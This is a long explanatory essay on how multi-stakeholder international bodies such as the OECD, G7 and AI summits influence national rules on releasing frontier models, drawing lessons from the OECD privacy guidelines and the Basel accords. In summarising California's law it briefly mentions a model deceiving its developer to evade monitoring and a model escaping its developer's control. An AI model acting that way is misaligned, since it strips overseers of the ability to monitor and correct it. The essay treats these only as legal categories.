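# How multi-stakeholder international processes produce lasting AI policy and shape national rules on releasing models

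## The international bodies and the national rules they try to shape

International AI policy consists largely of principles, codes and testing methods that governments agree on, usually after hearing from companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large advanced economies, first discussed AI at ministerial level in 2016 (Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the United Nations, a series of AI summits and a network of government testing institutes have since taken up the subject. Most of what they produce is voluntary. Rules with penalties come mainly from the European Union and from national or state legislatures, including those of California, New York and Illinois.

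An international text can influence those laws in several ways. Legislators may copy its wording, refer to it, or turn companies' voluntary pledges into legal requirements. A standards body may turn it into a technical standard, and a regulator may adopt a testing method that several governments developed together. Some laws deliberately make room for outside standards. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to explain how they build "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into their safety documents. The law names no particular standard, so what it requires in practice depends partly on what bodies outside California write.

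### Who takes part and who decides

In a multi-stakeholder process, companies, researchers and civil society groups take part alongside governments, with or without a vote. This definition is loose because people use the term for processes that give these groups very different amounts of influence.

Most often, governments decide after consulting others. The OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI began with an informal group of experts nominated by governments and, to some extent, by industry, trade unions, academia and civil society. The group drafted an input document, which committees of government delegates then reworked and adopted. According to Natorski, the chair steered the debate towards a text that the United States could accept. Governments can also exclude outsiders from the stages that matter. When the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, negotiated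 its AI convention, the states closed the most sensitive stage to outsiders at the request of the United States.

A more demanding design has all parties draft together. The clearest example comes from internet governance, where an April 2024 meeting in São Paulo produced a statement that NETmundial+10 (2024) describes as the non-binding outcome of an open, bottom-up process among governments, companies, civil society, engineers and academics. The statement came with NETmundial's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines*, which set out 12 steps. Organisers identify everyone whom a decision affects, circulate drafts, report how they used the comments and why, and then involve all the relevant parties in the decision. The wider community can then object to an outcome that conflicts with its interests. The guidelines also serve as a check on processes that are multi-stakeholder "only by their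 name". Many of the AI processes would struggle with the open decision-making step, since Natorski finds that non-state participants typically enter at the consultation stage and governments settle the text.

Companies can also make the promises themselves, while governments convene the meetings, publicise the promises and perhaps keep track of them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of Korean and global technology companies adopted a voluntary business pledge, and national leaders and ministers adopted two separate declarations. Developers of the most capable models also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, promising to publish how they would handle severe risks.

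Some real cases are hard to classify. Six governments, ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four civil society organisations signed the Paris Call of November 2026, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026), in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. In the text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit themselves jointly. But signing a document together is weaker evidence of shared power than drafting it together, and the list of signatories does not show who drafted this one.

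Not all governments want non-government groups to take part in international cooperation on AI. Natorski reads China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 as treating countries as the only proper participants.

### The bodies in outline

The bodies in the table below differ most in whether they can make binding rules. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop testing methods. Several have dropped "safety" from their names: the British one is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

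| Body | Members | Powers over AI | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 mostly wealthy countries | Can adopt binding Decisions, but its AI text is a non-binding Recommendation | Permanent secretariat in Paris |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part | None; it issues statements and voluntary codes | No permanent secretariat; the presidency rotates each year |
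| AI summits | Whichever governments, companies and groups the host invites | None; participants sign declarations or pledges | The host government |
| The Network | Ten founding members: nine countries and the EU | None; members run joint tests and share methods | No separate secretariat; a member coordinates |
| European Union | 27 countries | Binding law, with fines | The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models |
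| United Nations | 193 countries | General Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind | Permanent Secretariat in New York, plus specialised agencies |

Smaller bodies such as the OECD and the G7 have a reach beyond their formal members. Natorski counts 47 adherents to the OECD Recommendation in 2024, nine of them from outside the organisation. Supporters of the G7's Hiroshima Process, which in 2023 produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI (the Hiroshima Code), include 54 countries and the EU. Supporting a process is much easier for a government than passing a law, so these figures are a better measure of interest than of influence.

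### Soft law and binding law

Soft law means written commitments that no court can enforce, such as principles, codes and declarations. Its opposite is hard law, which is binding. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) divides hard law into statutes that legislatures pass and regulations that the executive adopts. It also classes technical standards and certifications as soft law, and notes that firms, non-profit groups and standards bodies tend to write them.

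The OECD issues both binding and non-binding instruments. A Decision of its Council binds every member that did not abstain. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD calls it a "political commitment" and expects that those who adhere "will do their best to implement" it. A government that ignores a Recommendation faces awkward questions from its peers but no legal action.

Voluntary commitments can become legally binding. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer in talks with the regulator about a dangerous model may offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission may then make that offer binding by a formal decision. The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task) can use to show that they meet their legal duties under the Act.

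### What a release rule contains

A release rule is any rule on what a developer must do before, at or after making a model available. Most of the rules relevant to the cases concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Because the level of capability this implies keeps changing, legislators rely on something they can count, usually the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

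California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. Illinois uses the same figure, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), finds a common template across the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The EU uses a lower threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, according to the copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu, and classifies such models as general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall in the EU's stricter class but outside California's law.

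Developers encounter capability testing early. Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods. These include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. Pre-deployment evaluation is testing before release by the developer, a government body or an outside evaluator. Under California's definition of "deploy", a developer that gives a model to a third party mainly for evaluation has not yet deployed it, and so has not triggered the duties that come with a launch.

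A developer may also have to publish a safety framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California requires one from any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the state defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The company sets its own thresholds and must then comply with its framework. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version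 and its reasons for the change.

In California, developers must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as they release a model. It covers basic information such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Most already publish similar information in a system card or model card, which the law permits.

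Government access before release goes further, since officials examine the model instead of reading about it. The Commission has had the power to evaluate models before release since August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The regulator can use this power when it sees reason to, but a developer does not need a permit for every launch. The underlying duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, and became enforceable a year later, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

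State rules also cover incident reporting after a model's release. A developer in California has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The Illinois bill, before the governor signed it, set a shorter deadline of 72 hours from when a developer had reasonable grounds to believe an incident had occurred.

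Outside audits are the newest element in American AI law. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit, under an act its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the audits in 2028, bars financial ties between auditor and developer, and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and met its other duties under the same section. This does not establish that the model is safe, because a company could comply faithfully with a weak framework.

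The last power is to delay or withdraw a model. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The request is backed by possible fines, which Stan puts at up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), a Commission spokesperson publicly reminded developers of the recall power. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Brussels had not previously raised this power in connection with specific incidents. California's law has no equivalent, since it requires developers to make disclosures but leaves the decision to release a model with them.

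### Models that nobody can take back

Regulating a model is harder once its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. After an open-weight release, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can quickly add a safeguard or switch the model off. It can't do either to copies that other people have downloaded. A regulator can still order the developer to stop offering downloads, which slows the model's spread, but it can't retrieve the copies already made. Incident reports are also less useful, because the developer may never learn what other people do with its model.

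Almost all the protection a release rule gives against a dangerous open-weight model must therefore come before publication. The EU nonetheless exempts free open-source models from two documentation duties, according to the Hogan Lovells chart *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The chart shows no such exemption from the duties that apply to models with systemic risk, which are evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

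### What "durable" means

A policy is durable if it survives a change of government, a new generation of models, or the refusal of one major country or company. A policy can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that it is durable should specify which test it passes. A durable policy is also not necessarily a good one, since a declaration may last for decades because it requires nothing of anyone.

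A newly elected government can revoke even legally binding policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave federal agencies binding instructions, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, within days of taking office. New models can also make a rule's definitions obsolete. A compute threshold that once covered only the leading systems may later cover dozens of ordinary ones, or miss a dangerous model that needed less computing power. The EU and California both planned for this. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions.

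At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse the closing statement, which had more than 60 signatories, including China and India. Whether the statement has had any lasting use depends on what the signatories have done since without those two countries.

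## Why agreements among many parties are expected to last

Supporters of multi-stakeholder processes expect non-binding agreements to last, even though the officials who negotiate them move on and no court will hold their successors to the terms. AI agreements are too young to test the supporters' reasons properly. The OECD's AI Recommendation, one of the oldest, dates only from 2019. Two agreements with a longer record are the OECD's privacy guidelines of 1980 and the Basel accords, which since 1988 have set how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses.

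### The arguments and their weak points

Companies may keep more faithfully to rules that they helped to write. In a 2019 passage that Natorski quotes, Dafoe expected multilateral organisations to offer a joint forum for working out norms, where participants could "signal sincere commitment" to developing AI for shared benefit. In Canada in the 1990s, for example, a committee of companies, government bodies, trade unions and civil society groups wrote a voluntary model privacy code under the Canadian Standards Association, starting from the OECD guidelines. It would have been hard for businesses to call the code's principles unworkable, because their own representatives had helped to draft them. Canada then incorporated the code directly into a statute that took effect in January 2001, according to the OECD's *The Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2011).

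Outsiders also know things that officials don't. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors behind the accords, spent almost six years preparing its second accord. It consulted banks and outside observers extensively to make capital requirements follow risk more closely, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*. AI regulators probably need such help even more, because developers hold most of the information about their own models.

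The danger is capture, in which the companies with the most staff at the negotiations shape the rules to suit themselves. From 1996 the Basel Committee let banks use internal models to measure some of their risks, and the second accord widened the practice. The Committee's studies later found a "worrying degree of variability" in the results, and its 2017 reforms limited how far a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own model. The Bank for International Settlements doesn't blame lobbying for this, and there was a reasonable technical case for internal models, because fixed risk categories are crude. Still, regulated firms had gained a large role in measuring their own risk, and the correction took two decades. A rule on releasing models that relies on developers' own evaluations runs a similar risk.

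Another argument for durability is that shared rules lower costs. *Facilitating trade through regulatory cooperation* (2019), a study of two World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, holds that cooperation between regulators can reduce trade costs while respecting their different objectives. AI rules contain plenty of duplication to reduce. Faveri and colleagues point to datasets of more than 200 American laws and regulations and more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and they describe firms that can't tell which frameworks to follow. Once a company has organised its compliance around one shared text, it has a reason to defend that text against change. Large international companies have the most to gain from shared rules, and Google.org paid for the study by Faveri and colleagues.

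Shared wording saves money only if it means the same thing everywhere, but the easiest way to get many governments to sign is to choose words that commit none of them to much. Natorski cites Jobin and colleagues' 2019 comparison of AI ethics guidelines, which found the same five core principles (transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy), though organisations differed substantially in how they interpreted and applied them. If one country takes "transparency" to mean a public summary and another takes it to mean access to source code, a developer still has to meet two different requirements.

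A shared text does not help much in countries that took no part in writing it and see no reason to adopt it. Natorski finds that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI. In banking, though, the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, approved the first Basel accord, and virtually every country with internationally active banks went on to adopt it. The Basel Committee brought outside supervisors into its drafting in the 1990s, and its membership has since grown to 28 jurisdictions. Countries excluded at the start can evidently be included later, although the latecomers to Basel joined a system whose basic design others had chosen.

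Scholars of soft law add that governments can sign a non-binding text earlier, while they are still unsure what they want, because they give up less and usually need no ratification. They can then revise it as they learn. In September 1980 the OECD and the Council of Europe adopted texts on data protection with largely consistent core principles. The OECD's non-binding guidelines applied at once, while states could not begin to ratify the Council of Europe's binding convention until 1981. The OECD credits the lasting influence of its guidelines partly to their non-binding form, along with their brevity, plain language and neutrality between technologies. Revision worked for the first Basel accord, which the Basel Committee amended in 1991, 1995 and 1996.

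But amending details is much quicker than negotiating a new agreement. The Committee proposed its second accord in June 1999 and published it in June 2004. By the time an AI body working at that speed finished its rules, developers would have replaced the models the rules were written for. Drafters can try to avoid this problem by using general terms that outlast the technology, but they then risk making the text so vague that every government reads it its own way. Even general terms become outdated. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Development of current Australian privacy principles* quotes Michael Kirby, the Australian judge who chaired the group that drafted the privacy guidelines, as saying in 1999 that they were "already showing signs of their age".

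### Five routes into national law

Scholars of policy diffusion, the spread of policies from one government to another, usually distinguish four causes. Governments learn from results elsewhere, compete for trade and investment, imitate countries they respect, or give way to pressure from stronger ones. These causes explain why a government might adopt an international text, which can then enter national rules by any of five routes.

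The simplest way for an agreement to last is for countries to copy its wording into national law. Legislative drafters take a definition or a list of duties, adapt it to local law and put it before their parliament. Once passed, the law remains in force even if the international body collapses or the country leaves. However, later improvements to the agreement don't change the national law unless parliament amends it.

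A legislature can instead refer to the outside text. The reference may be specific, as in New Zealand's 2010 amendment to its Privacy Act, which names the OECD guidelines, or open-ended, as in California's AI law, which mentions "international standards". Open-ended references let the content change without a new vote, but they are easy to satisfy on paper, particularly where a company only has to explain how it took the standards into account.

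Company pledges take a longer path to becoming law. Companies first make a public promise, which gives legislators a list of duties the industry has already accepted as feasible. A law then adds penalties and extends the duties to firms that made no pledge. Canada's model code followed roughly this path, although a mixed committee had written it. Opposition is weakest to duties that companies already perform, so this route tends to make existing practice permanent rather than demand something new.

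Shared testing methods can spread without any legislature voting on them. Experts from several governments develop a test together, run it on the same system, and compare results until they trust the method. A regulator whose law already requires up-to-date evaluation can then accept the test as a way to comply. Trade law also encourages governments to accept one another's results. Article 6.1 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires members to do so "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the other country's procedure gives equivalent assurance.

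### Technical standards and Article 2.4

The remaining route is through technical standards. The WTO agreement, which binds its members, covers technical regulations, meaning compulsory rules about products. When a country needs such a regulation and relevant international standards exist or are nearly finished, Article 2.4 says that the country "shall use them, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis". A voluntary standard therefore becomes the expected starting point for law in every WTO member.

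Article 2.5 rewards countries for following the international standard. If their regulation also serves a legitimate aim such as safety or national security, other members must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, although they can try to rebut the presumption. If a country departs from the standard and its rule may significantly affect trade, Article 2.9 requires it to notify other members through the WTO's secretariat early enough to make changes, and to take their written comments into account.

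The duty has a wide exception. A government need not use a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for its aim, so a government that believes the existing standards don't deal with catastrophic risks from AI has an obvious defence. It may also skip the advance notice for urgent problems of safety or national security, as long as it notifies the other members immediately after adopting the rule.

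It is less clear how far the agreement covers AI models. It applies to products, and WTO judges ask whether a measure concerns an identifiable product, sets out characteristics of that product, and is compulsory. Rules for a medical device that contains AI easily meet this test. A model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service, and a duty to publish a safety framework concerns the developer's conduct at least as much as the model's characteristics. Laws passed by a state such as California can still be covered, because Article 3 requires national governments to take reasonable measures to ensure that lower levels of government comply.

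On AI, governments have used the agreement mainly to question one another's draft rules. The EU notified its proposed AI Act in November 2021. In March 2022, China objected in the WTO committee that the definition of an AI system was too broad, and asked the EU to drop a requirement that developers give authorities access to source code. The EU defended both provisions, saying that it had based the definition on the OECD's and that authorities would need to make a reasoned request for the code. Such exchanges can improve a law or expose a disagreement early, but they do not make countries adopt the same rules.

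### The privacy guidelines of 1980

The OECD took up computers and privacy in 1969. In 1977 about 300 people, including some from the private sector, attended a symposium on the subject, but a group of government experts drafted the OECD's privacy guidelines. The guidelines had two conflicting aims, to protect personal data and to stop new privacy laws from blocking the flow of data between countries. Kirby later called it "something of a miracle" that they emerged at all. They set out eight short principles for national use, on matters such as limiting collection, keeping data secure and letting people see and correct their records, and covered international flows in a separate part. In the preface, the OECD (1980) presented the principles as ones governments could build into existing laws or use as the basis for new ones.

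Governments that had no data protection law made the most use of the OECD guidelines. Australia had no significant law of this kind in 1980 (Clarke 1989, *The Australian Privacy Act 1988 as an Implementation of the OECD Data Protection Guidelines*). It passed one in 1988 with 11 principles based directly on the guidelines, and the preamble cites the OECD's recommendation. New Zealand followed in 1993, Korea and Canada had laws in force in 2001, and Japan passed its act in 2003. Mexico legislated only in 2010, thirty years after the guidelines appeared. In the United States, the Department of Commerce instead wrote to 750 corporations urging them to adopt the guidelines, while Congress kept to separate laws for fields such as health care and credit reporting.

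The OECD was judging its own work when it called this record "a remarkable success", and similar laws can have different origins. More than a third of the OECD's 24 members already had national legislation by 1980. An American government committee had listed several of the same ideas in 1973, and a consensus on core principles had formed by the middle of the decade. The 1995 EU directive also strongly influenced laws outside Europe. It was binding in Europe and restricted transfers of data to other countries. The OECD describes its own influence on the directive as unclear. Australia's act is better evidence of the guidelines' influence than Japan's because it came before the directive and its text cites the OECD.

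The guidelines were least successful on international data flows, the problem that had led the OECD to work on privacy. Australia, New Zealand and Canada presumed that data could move freely and treated restrictions as exceptions, while Korea and Japan prohibited transfers without consent. According to the OECD, the guidelines did more to shape national laws than to balance privacy against barriers to data flows. The same pattern may appear in AI agreements, because a government gives up less by copying principles that bind companies at home than by accepting limits on its own actions.

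The principles in Australia's original act were not amended between 1988 and the Australian Law Reform Commission's review about two decades later. The Commission quotes a critic, John Gaudin, who thought the OECD's principles were too tied to 1970s technology to accommodate later changes. The OECD, however, considered them remarkably adaptable. The broad principles remained usable, but by 2011 the OECD acknowledged that the concept of a "data controller", the party responsible for personal data, might no longer cover everyone who handled it online.

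### The Basel accords, 1988 to 2026

The Basel Committee was formed at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed. It issued its first capital accord in July 1988, after receiving comments on a draft published seven months earlier. The accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. For example, a $100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as $50, so the bank must hold $4 of capital against it. The handbook entry *International banking regulation* describes the accord as the compulsory standard for internationally operating banks in most jurisdictions.

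That result is striking because the agreement becomes law only when each country writes it into its own rules. The Committee's membership helps to explain it. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors, many of which write or enforce their own countries' rules, so they can often carry out the standards they negotiate. The accord also gave them a numerical target and a deadline, which made failure easy to see. Countries had a competitive reason to act together too, because one that raised capital requirements alone would put its own banks at a disadvantage. The Bank for International Settlements has also recorded peer reviews since 2012. Between 2012 and 2016, the Committee checked every member's risk-based capital rules, and many members corrected theirs during the process.

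Even so, the standards were not good enough. Banks entered the financial crisis of 2007–09 with too much debt and too few assets they could quickly turn into cash. The Committee responded with a third accord and completed its last major parts in 2017. The United States has still not fully implemented those parts. American regulators proposed rules in 2023, but in March 2026, under a new administration, they withdrew that proposal and issued replacements, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reported that the new package would implement the international agreement while lowering capital requirements for banks of all sizes. On 1 December the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress to expect a final vote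 by the end of the month, according to Schroeder's *Bowman: Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* (2026).

Nine years after the Committee completed it, the agreement has survived a change of government, in a form that the new government prefers. This counts as a success if the only test is whether the United States "implements Basel", but comparing the capital that the 2023 and 2026 proposals would require shows how much room a new government had within the same agreement.

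### Questions to ask of each case

It matters more who wrote an agreement's first draft and who could reject the final one than who signed it. A list of signatories doesn't show who drafted the text, and a company may shape a text it never signs. It also matters whether the negotiators had the power to carry out the agreement at home, as the bank supervisors in Basel often did and diplomats usually don't.

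A general resemblance between an agreement and a law is weak evidence of what governments adopted, so the comparison has to cover each duty in the agreement, including those that governments left out. The privacy guidelines, for example, would look like a complete success if one counted only their eight domestic principles.

If a statute explicitly cites an international agreement, that is strong evidence that the agreement influenced it, and so is unusual wording that appears in both texts. If a law merely resembles an agreement, both may have borrowed from the same earlier source, or the legislature may have been responding to pressure from a large market. Dates can at least rule out the influence of a later text on an earlier one.

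Whether a rule has lasted depends on what developers still have to do under it, because a government can keep a rule's name while weakening its requirements.

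## The OECD AI Principles and the shared definition of an AI system

The OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI consists mainly of ten short passages, the OECD AI Principles. Five are values for anyone who builds or runs AI systems: inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The other five advise governments on research, infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation. A two-sentence definition of an AI system precedes the principles. It has had a clearer effect on law than anything else in the document, and legislators in Europe, North America and Asia have copied or adapted it.

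### From an expert group to the Council

In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to set up an expert group to work out possible principles. According to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group had more than 50 experts from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and academia, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee, made up of government delegates, drafted the Recommendation from the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft in mid-March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019 in the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body.

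According to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019), 42 countries signed up at the launch. They were the OECD's 36 members at the time and six partners. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and India, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's. The whole process took about a year, far less than the second Basel accord, but the OECD's delegates did not have to agree on any figures, deadlines or penalties. The Basel negotiators had to settle how much capital banks must hold.

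The Council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed only the definition, less than a month after the committee approved the new wording. It added "content" to the list of an AI system's outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. It also recognised that a system's objectives may be implicit and that some systems keep changing after deployment.

The May 2024 revision was broader. It addressed disinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and moved the passages on traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle. It also called for mechanisms to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. The OECD's report to ministers on the Recommendation (2024) linked this addition to discussions at the UK's AI Safety Summit, six months earlier, about humans losing control of AI. The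 summit had no power to make rules, but an idea discussed there became part of a text that more than 40 governments had promised to follow.

### What adherence commits a government to

Countries that adhere to the Recommendation, whether or not they belong to the OECD, agree to "promote and implement" the five values and to follow the five policy recommendations at home. This promise is non-binding and the OECD sets no minimum, so a government can fulfil it with a strategy document, a research budget or a statute.

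Monitoring depends mostly on what governments choose to submit. Twice a year the OECD invites national contact points to report new policies through a structured survey, which feeds a public database. The digital policy committee also reports to the Council on how well the Recommendation is working. It first did so in 2024. The next report is due within five years of the 2024 revision, and later ones at least every ten years. This is weaker than the Basel Committee's peer reviews of its members' rules.

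In February, the OECD (2026) published an AI Index that combines indicators of national AI capabilities with measures of progress on the Recommendation. The index concentrates on the five recommendations to governments, according to the OECD's description, so a country could presumably score well for computing capacity and training programmes even if its developers disclosed very little.

Adherence to the Recommendation is also a condition of joining the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada, France and 13 other founding members launched in 2020 to support research and pilot projects. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work and kept its name. It now has 46 member countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. New members must also pay €20,000 a year and win the consensus of existing members. Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025 and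 joined GPAI in February 2026, so the adherence requirement may have encouraged it to sign. The requirement did not apply to all existing members. India, Senegal and Serbia belonged to the merged partnership from the start, though none was among the adherents that the OECD listed in December 2023.

Non-government groups have a regular role in the merged body but do not control it. Senior representatives of business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community sit on its Council beside ministers, and some also sit on the steering group that prepares proposals. In the Plenary, which approves the work programme and endorses policy papers, these groups are observers and do not take part in decisions. More than 500 experts do much of the technical work.

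### What the counts can't show

The OECD gives the number of adherents as 47, the same figure it announced in its statement on the May revision (OECD, 2024), when the list already included the EU. The total now looks slightly out of date. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) counted ten non-member adherents, presumably including the EU, which makes 48 with the 38 members.

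The OECD's database of national AI policies held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions in January 2024, the date of the last dated total. Adherents and the EU had reported 850 of them. The OECD now describes the database as covering more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, while the database's OECD background page gives "almost 70 countries". These are probably counts of different things.

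These numbers show that governments are active on AI, but they are much weaker evidence that the principles caused the activity, because governments would have funded AI research and training anyway. The 2024 report lists a 2016 French law on the transparency of government algorithms as an example of the transparency principle, but that law is three years older than the Recommendation. The report also cites Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act several times. That bill lapsed when the Canadian parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

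The report also has limited evidence of what governments think. It states that "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks of advanced AI, but the chart behind this claim combines the answers of seven respondents, compared with seventeen for the corresponding chart on opportunities.

Better evidence comes from comparing the content of laws. In *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, Fritz and Giardini (2024) sorted every provision of 11 AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions into more than 70 kinds of requirement and matched each kind to an OECD principle. Accountability accounted for over 40% of the requirements in the EU's AI Act and over 30% of those in American rulebooks. In China, over 30% of requirements concerned fairness, a larger share than in any other jurisdiction studied. Governments also pursued the same principle by different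 means. For transparency, some gave people a right to information, others required public disclosure, and others made developers watermark AI-generated content.

China had not adhered to the Recommendation, yet its rules fit the OECD's categories as readily as Europe's do. These categories are broad enough to fit almost any AI law, so a good fit does not show that the drafters took anything from the OECD.

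### One definition in five other texts

When a law repeats the OECD's wording, the match is hard to dismiss as coincidence. The OECD currently defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that, for "explicit or implicit objectives", "infers, from the input ...", how to produce outputs such as content, predictions, decisions and recommendations. These outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". The definition's second sentence says that systems differ in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment.

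The 2019 version was narrower. It referred to "human-defined objectives" and "real or virtual environments", did not mention content or inference, and described AI systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Readers can use these differences to tell which version a legislature worked from.

| Text | Kept from the OECD's 2023 wording | Changed, added or left out |
|---|---|---|
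| EU AI Act, Article 3(1), 2024 | Machine-based system; explicit or implicit objectives; inference from input; all four outputs; physical or virtual environments | One sentence instead of two; "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy"; "may exhibit adaptiveness" |
| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 2, 2024 | Nearly everything, including the second sentence | Outputs "may" influence environments, where the OECD has "can" |
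| California SB 53, 2025 | Machine-based system; explicit or implicit objectives; inference from input; physical or virtual environments; varying autonomy | Defines a "model", not a system; adds "engineered"; leaves out the examples of outputs and adaptiveness |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, 2024 (in translation) | Inference; autonomy and adaptiveness; predictions, recommendations and decisions | "Given" objectives and "real" environments, as in 2019; leaves out content and input |
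| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Only what the 2019 and 2023 versions share | "Human-defined objectives" and "real or virtual environments", as in 2019; adds a sentence on how systems perceive and model their surroundings |

The convention's wording is closest to the OECD's, and the EU AI Act's is nearly as close. Recital 12, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, shows that the EU intended this similarity. It states that the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI" to provide legal certainty and encourage international convergence. The recital does not name the OECD, but the EU had already told other WTO members that it based its definition on the OECD's.

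The OECD may also have borrowed some wording from the EU. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act already listed "content" among an AI system's outputs, two years before the OECD did. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version with "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", and the OECD used both phrases in its revised definition that November. It is unclear from the dates whether Parliament had anticipated the OECD's revision or the OECD took Parliament's language. However, the OECD says it replaced "real" with "physical" partly for "alignment with other international processes".

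The timing also suggests coordination. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, a month after the OECD finished its update. The OECD's account refers to a "window of opportunity" for changing the definition that year, and Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the EU to use the new definition. The shared definition is therefore better seen as a joint product than as an OECD text that the EU received. Many of the same governments took part in both processes, which made it easier to keep the two texts consistent.

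The evidence of copying is clearer in the United States. The 2020 act repeats most of the 2019 definition word for word, and its extra sentence is based on a longer description by the OECD's expert group. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the act's definition, as did the January 2025 order with which President Trump began replacing Biden's policy. The definition stayed in use even though the change of government ended much of the related policy, probably because neither side had reason to dispute it.

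A definition copied into a statute does not change when the OECD revises the original. The OECD names the United States among the jurisdictions that use its definition, but the 2020 act uses the version that the OECD replaced in 2023 because it no longer described the technology well enough. Congress would have to amend the act to adopt the new definition. South Korea's later act mixes old and new wording and defines generative AI separately.

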